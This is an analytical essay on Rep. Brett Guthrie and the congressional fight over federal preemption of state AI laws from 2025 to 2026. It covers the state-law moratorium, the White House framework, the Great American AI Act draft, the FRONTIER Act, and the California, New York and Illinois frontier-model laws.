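Guthrie replied to state leaders on June 24, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." That was wrong about AI-specific protections, because the House text added no federal ones. Pallone had raised this objection on May 21 in a statement Schrier read for him, saying Republicans had "absolutely no national bill ready to go." He also cited the report of Obernolte's own bipartisan task force against the moratorium. The task force had recommended studying preemption and, if Congress went ahead, using precise definitions and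 scope.

Obernolte and Thierer replied that general laws would remain in force. Obernolte told critics to read the bill, saying that states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said that existing consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws already apply to AI. If courts had read the exceptions as Obernolte did, the critics' word "nothing" would also have been an overstatement.

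However, general laws mostly work after someone has been hurt. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, Kak described the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. She wanted rules that apply beforehand, such as requirements to tell users they are talking to a machine and to remind them of it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thought the ban would leave California unable to protect people from discrimination or from landlords using AI to raise rents.

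Guthrie's example of good federal regulation was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed two days before the hearing. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, within two days of a victim's request. The House passed it 409 to 2, so Congress could agree on how to address a narrow AI harm. Schrier welcomed the law but pointed out that it helps victims only after the images are online. The act does not address most subjects of state AI law, including automated decisions about jobs and housing.

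At the markup, Guthrie told members that Congress must do "our work" on AI and admitted, "I'm not saying we have," according to Privacy Daily. Under the moratorium, a tenant or job applicant would have lost the state rule and had only Guthrie's assurance of a federal one until Congress acted.

### Pressure on Congress

Trahan predicted that the ban would give Congress another reason not to act. Companies that dislike differing state laws may accept federal duties in exchange for a single standard. If Congress suspends the state laws first, they already have much of what they want and risk little by opposing the federal bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York said at the markup that industry lobbying had already kept Congress from enacting any of the task force's proposals.

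Obernolte thought the states were the obstacle to federal legislation. He told the May 21 hearing that they had acted first on privacy and felt "a creative ownership" over their laws, so they fought every attempt to replace them. He thought a moratorium would prevent the same thing from happening with AI. *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations* (Gross, 2025) reported that critics questioned why state laws would prevent Congress from legislating. The history of privacy legislation partly supports Obernolte, since California's objections helped stop the 2022 bill. But Trahan blamed the 2024 failure on technology lobbying and Republican leaders, and a ban on state laws would not have removed either. The Markup reported that four of the more than 220 federal AI bills proposed in 2024 passed.

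Thierer was less hopeful about Congress than Guthrie. He told the committee in April that it was unclear whether Congress could agree on a federal AI framework, and he offered the moratorium as a way around that problem. Guthrie saw the moratorium as a temporary measure until Congress passed a federal law. Thierer also valued it because it would give the industry a break from state regulation if Congress could not agree.

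Guthrie's flexibility about the ten years did not fix this. If a ban lasts as long as Congress needs, it gets longer when Congress delays. A fixed term of two to four years, as Polis preferred, would at least have made supporters of preemption worry about the expiry date. But Congress can extend even a short ban, as it did with the three-year internet tax moratorium of 1998, which it made permanent in 2016.

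## What Guthrie said and his committee did after the Senate vote

Radio Ink reported that the 99–1 vote surprised Guthrie, but he vowed to keep trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. He had backed Cruz and Blackburn's five-year compromise before it collapsed, which fits his June comments about accepting a shorter pause.

Guthrie's statements on preemption from the rest of 2025 are hard to find. Other Republicans said a lot about it, but their statements can't be taken as his views.

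In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led an attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025) wrote in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* on November 19 that Republicans were again "shopping language" to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The language never officially made it into the bill, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*.

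Guthrie's part in this, if any, is unclear. The armed services committees write the defense bill, so unlike in May, he had no text to release and no markup to run. Attaching preemption to the defense bill was much the same tactic as attaching it to the budget bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and members who disliked preemption would have had to vote against military policy to stop it. But the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, which the budget bill did not.

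### Trump's order and the White House framework

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. A month later he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave federal agencies until March 11, 2026, to take steps toward preemption. Only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to Jung's paper for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). On January 9 the department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states whose AI laws it considered unconstitutional, preempted by existing federal rules or otherwise unlawful.

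A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and the Justice Department can only ask a court to do so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has fought every federal preemption move since December 2025, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but agency rules can override state law when Congress has given the agency that power. Still, litigation achieved a result that Congress had not when Colorado stopped enforcing its AI law after the department joined xAI's lawsuit.

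The order also directed two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to propose a national policy for Congress to enact. The White House published the resulting four-page framework on March 20, 2026. It covered children's safety, copyright, jobs and several other subjects, and it opposed creating a new AI regulator. On preemption, the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for what other people do with their products. States would keep their general laws, their zoning power over data centers and control of their own AI purchases. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* called this more nuanced than blanket preemption. The framework also offered more than the moratorium had, because it listed some protections for Congress to enact, mostly for children.

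Guthrie endorsed the framework the same day in a joint statement with Scalise, Speaker Mike Johnson and the chairs of the Judiciary and Science committees. The five called it a roadmap for legislation and looked forward to "working across the aisle to enact a national framework," according to the House Judiciary Committee. They did not mention state laws or give a date. The statement is good evidence that Guthrie wanted a federal law and Democratic votes for it, but it gives little indication of how much state law he was prepared to override.

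The White House's position soon shifted. In June, Trump signed another order that set up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new models. By mid-July, his administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models for safety, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Four months earlier, Guthrie had endorsed a framework that ruled out a new regulator.

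### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before any formal introduction. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

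In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Each framework would explain how the developer judges whether a model poses such a risk, protects the model from theft, responds to safety incidents and handles risks from using the model internally. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft also included whistleblower protections and a role for independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

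Obernolte had defended the moratorium as a stopgap until Congress wrote federal rules, and he was now proposing some in the draft. Trahan and Scott Peters, one of the other Democrats, had opposed the moratorium without ruling out a national law. The draft was fairly consistent with all three members' earlier positions.

The draft would preempt some state rules without putting equivalent federal ones in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. The draft's duty to manage catastrophic risk does not replace a rule about training data. Her office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," but the draft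 made no distinction between that and preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

Safety groups objected the same day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that the draft would turn the floor under state laws into a ceiling. His group had already started running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak, saying, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

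Steinhauser's test is sensible, and the draft did better on catastrophic risk than on anything else. He also complained that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. That complaint is weaker, because the draft left states free to regulate how AI is used, which is what most of those laws do. A state rule on how a developer trains a model to behave around children would be a harder case.

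Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. By mid-June the draft had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) still described it as the best chance so far for significant federal action.

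Guthrie was not among the six members who released the draft. On July 1 he said Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year and that the bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). He did not endorse the proposal, but he did commit himself to a deadline, and he had more power than almost anyone else in the House to help meet it.

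### The FRONTIER Act

Three weeks later the same six members introduced the part of the draft that dealt with the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the company:

- Every such developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments, and would report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
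- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a risk framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

The revenue threshold for publishing a risk framework fell from $500 million in the June draft to $50 million, which brings in some companies that spend billions on AI but have little revenue yet. Developers that spend less than $1 billion on AI are exempt from this requirement, whatever their revenue. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary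 could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does override state law. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them and which incidents they must report. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors and control over government purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. California could still argue that duties already in force when the bill passed were not "new". The sponsors' summary would count against that argument, but a court might give more weight to the text.

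| | House-passed moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over state law | Most rules aimed at AI, including rules on its use | Rules specifically on model development | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| New federal duties for AI companies | None | Risk frameworks, incident reports, outside verification | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders |

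The proposals had narrowed, as their effects on Colorado's 2024 law show. The moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing the law. The June draft would have kept the law's duties on employers and landlords who use AI, but it might have preempted the duties on developers as regulation of AI development. The FRONTIER Act would not affect the law, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination in hiring. The bill would probably leave California's training-data law in place too.

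The bill is harsher than the moratorium in one respect, because its preemption has no expiry date and states could not return to these subjects unless Congress changed the law. Many people seem to have missed this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was still criticizing a three-year provision in the bill and warning that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The three-year term comes from the June draft.

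Fiefia's proposal would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Under section 9, Utah could not require the protocols or incident reports where they concern catastrophic risk. It could probably still require the employee protections, since whistleblowing is not among the three areas. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and the sponsors may disagree more about whether Congress will regulate well than about who should regulate.

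The bill could also end state disclosure rules months before the federal ones began. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal risk framework, but section 9 has no matching delay. Guthrie had promised in 2025 not to replace something with nothing, and the bill could temporarily do that. A clause keeping state rules in force until the federal duties start would prevent the gap.

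The bill went to Guthrie's committee and the Science Committee on July 23. As of early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action. Bill histories can omit hearings, but a committee vote would normally appear. Obernolte, Trahan, Peters and Erin Houchin of Indiana sponsored the bill and sit on Energy and Commerce. The four of them were enough to request a special meeting, which takes three signatures, but forcing one would have taken a majority of the committee.

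### What the committee passed instead

In March 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved several children's online safety bills. Guthrie said members owed this to parents and to the children "counting on us to get this right." The main bill, the KIDS Act, passed 28 to 24, and a bill on app stores passed 26 to 23. The committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap* does not cover the bills' effect on state law, so these votes can't be counted as votes on preemption. They do show that Guthrie was willing to advance technology bills without much Democratic support.

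At that markup, Houchin spoke in favor of the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI and to provide a crisis hotline when a child brings up suicide. The committee's list of votes has no separate vote on her bill. Roll Call noted that the children's section of the White House framework roughly matched the approach House Republicans had already taken in the markup.

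Committee members agreed far more on energy. In July they voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to keep households from paying for power lines and plants that data centers need. State regulators would have to consider a standard making large data centers pay the full cost, but could reject it. "This bill does not impose a federal mandate," said Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored it with Kathy Castor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). The same committee had tried to stop states from regulating AI software, but it left the decision about AI's electricity costs to them. States have long regulated retail electricity, which probably explains much of the difference.

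That week Guthrie released a discussion draft of his own, the POWER Act, which combined 19 bills on grid capacity, permits and rising demand from large users such as data centers. The House passed a bill on data center costs on September 16, the Associated Press reported, and President Trump signed a permitting law on December 3. In 2025 Guthrie had said the two things Congress needed to fix to beat China were energy and regulation, and by the end of 2026 he had results on energy.

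The July markup came too early for the FRONTIER Act. Guthrie had announced the markup's 29 bills on July 16, a week before the act's sponsors introduced it, and the committee got through only 17 of them. The act's absence from the September markup is harder to explain by timing. Guthrie scheduled that markup for September 2, with ten bills to cut red tape, lower costs and "unleash reliable nuclear energy," according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 10 Bills* (2026). He had called for an AI framework within the year, which by then had four months left.

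The Science Committee showed that a House panel could move AI bills that year. It took up ten at one meeting and adopted Obernolte's rewrite of an AI security bill by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Those bills were easier to move, since guidelines for federal data don't require any state to give up its laws. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked Johnson in September to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, but that did not mean they would do it quickly.

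### State frontier laws and the new majority

States continued to regulate AI after the Senate vote. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

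These laws both help and hurt Guthrie's case for a national standard. Developers now face two different reporting deadlines, an example of the patchwork he complained about in 2025. But the laws share a basic design, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of that design from the states, including published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits.

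Industry still wants a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued on December 1 that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, though he added that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal. His point about small firms applies better to rules on age checks or AI products than to the frontier laws, which mostly cover very large companies. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

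Democrats won the House in November, so Guthrie will lose the chair and his control over the committee's calendar when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. That is plausible, since several Democrats already support a national law, but they will probably ask for stronger federal rules in exchange for preemption.

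At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Republican leaders had until January 3 to attach preemption to a year-end bill, as Scalise had tried to do in 2025. Any bill Congress has not passed by then expires, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it under a Democratic chair.
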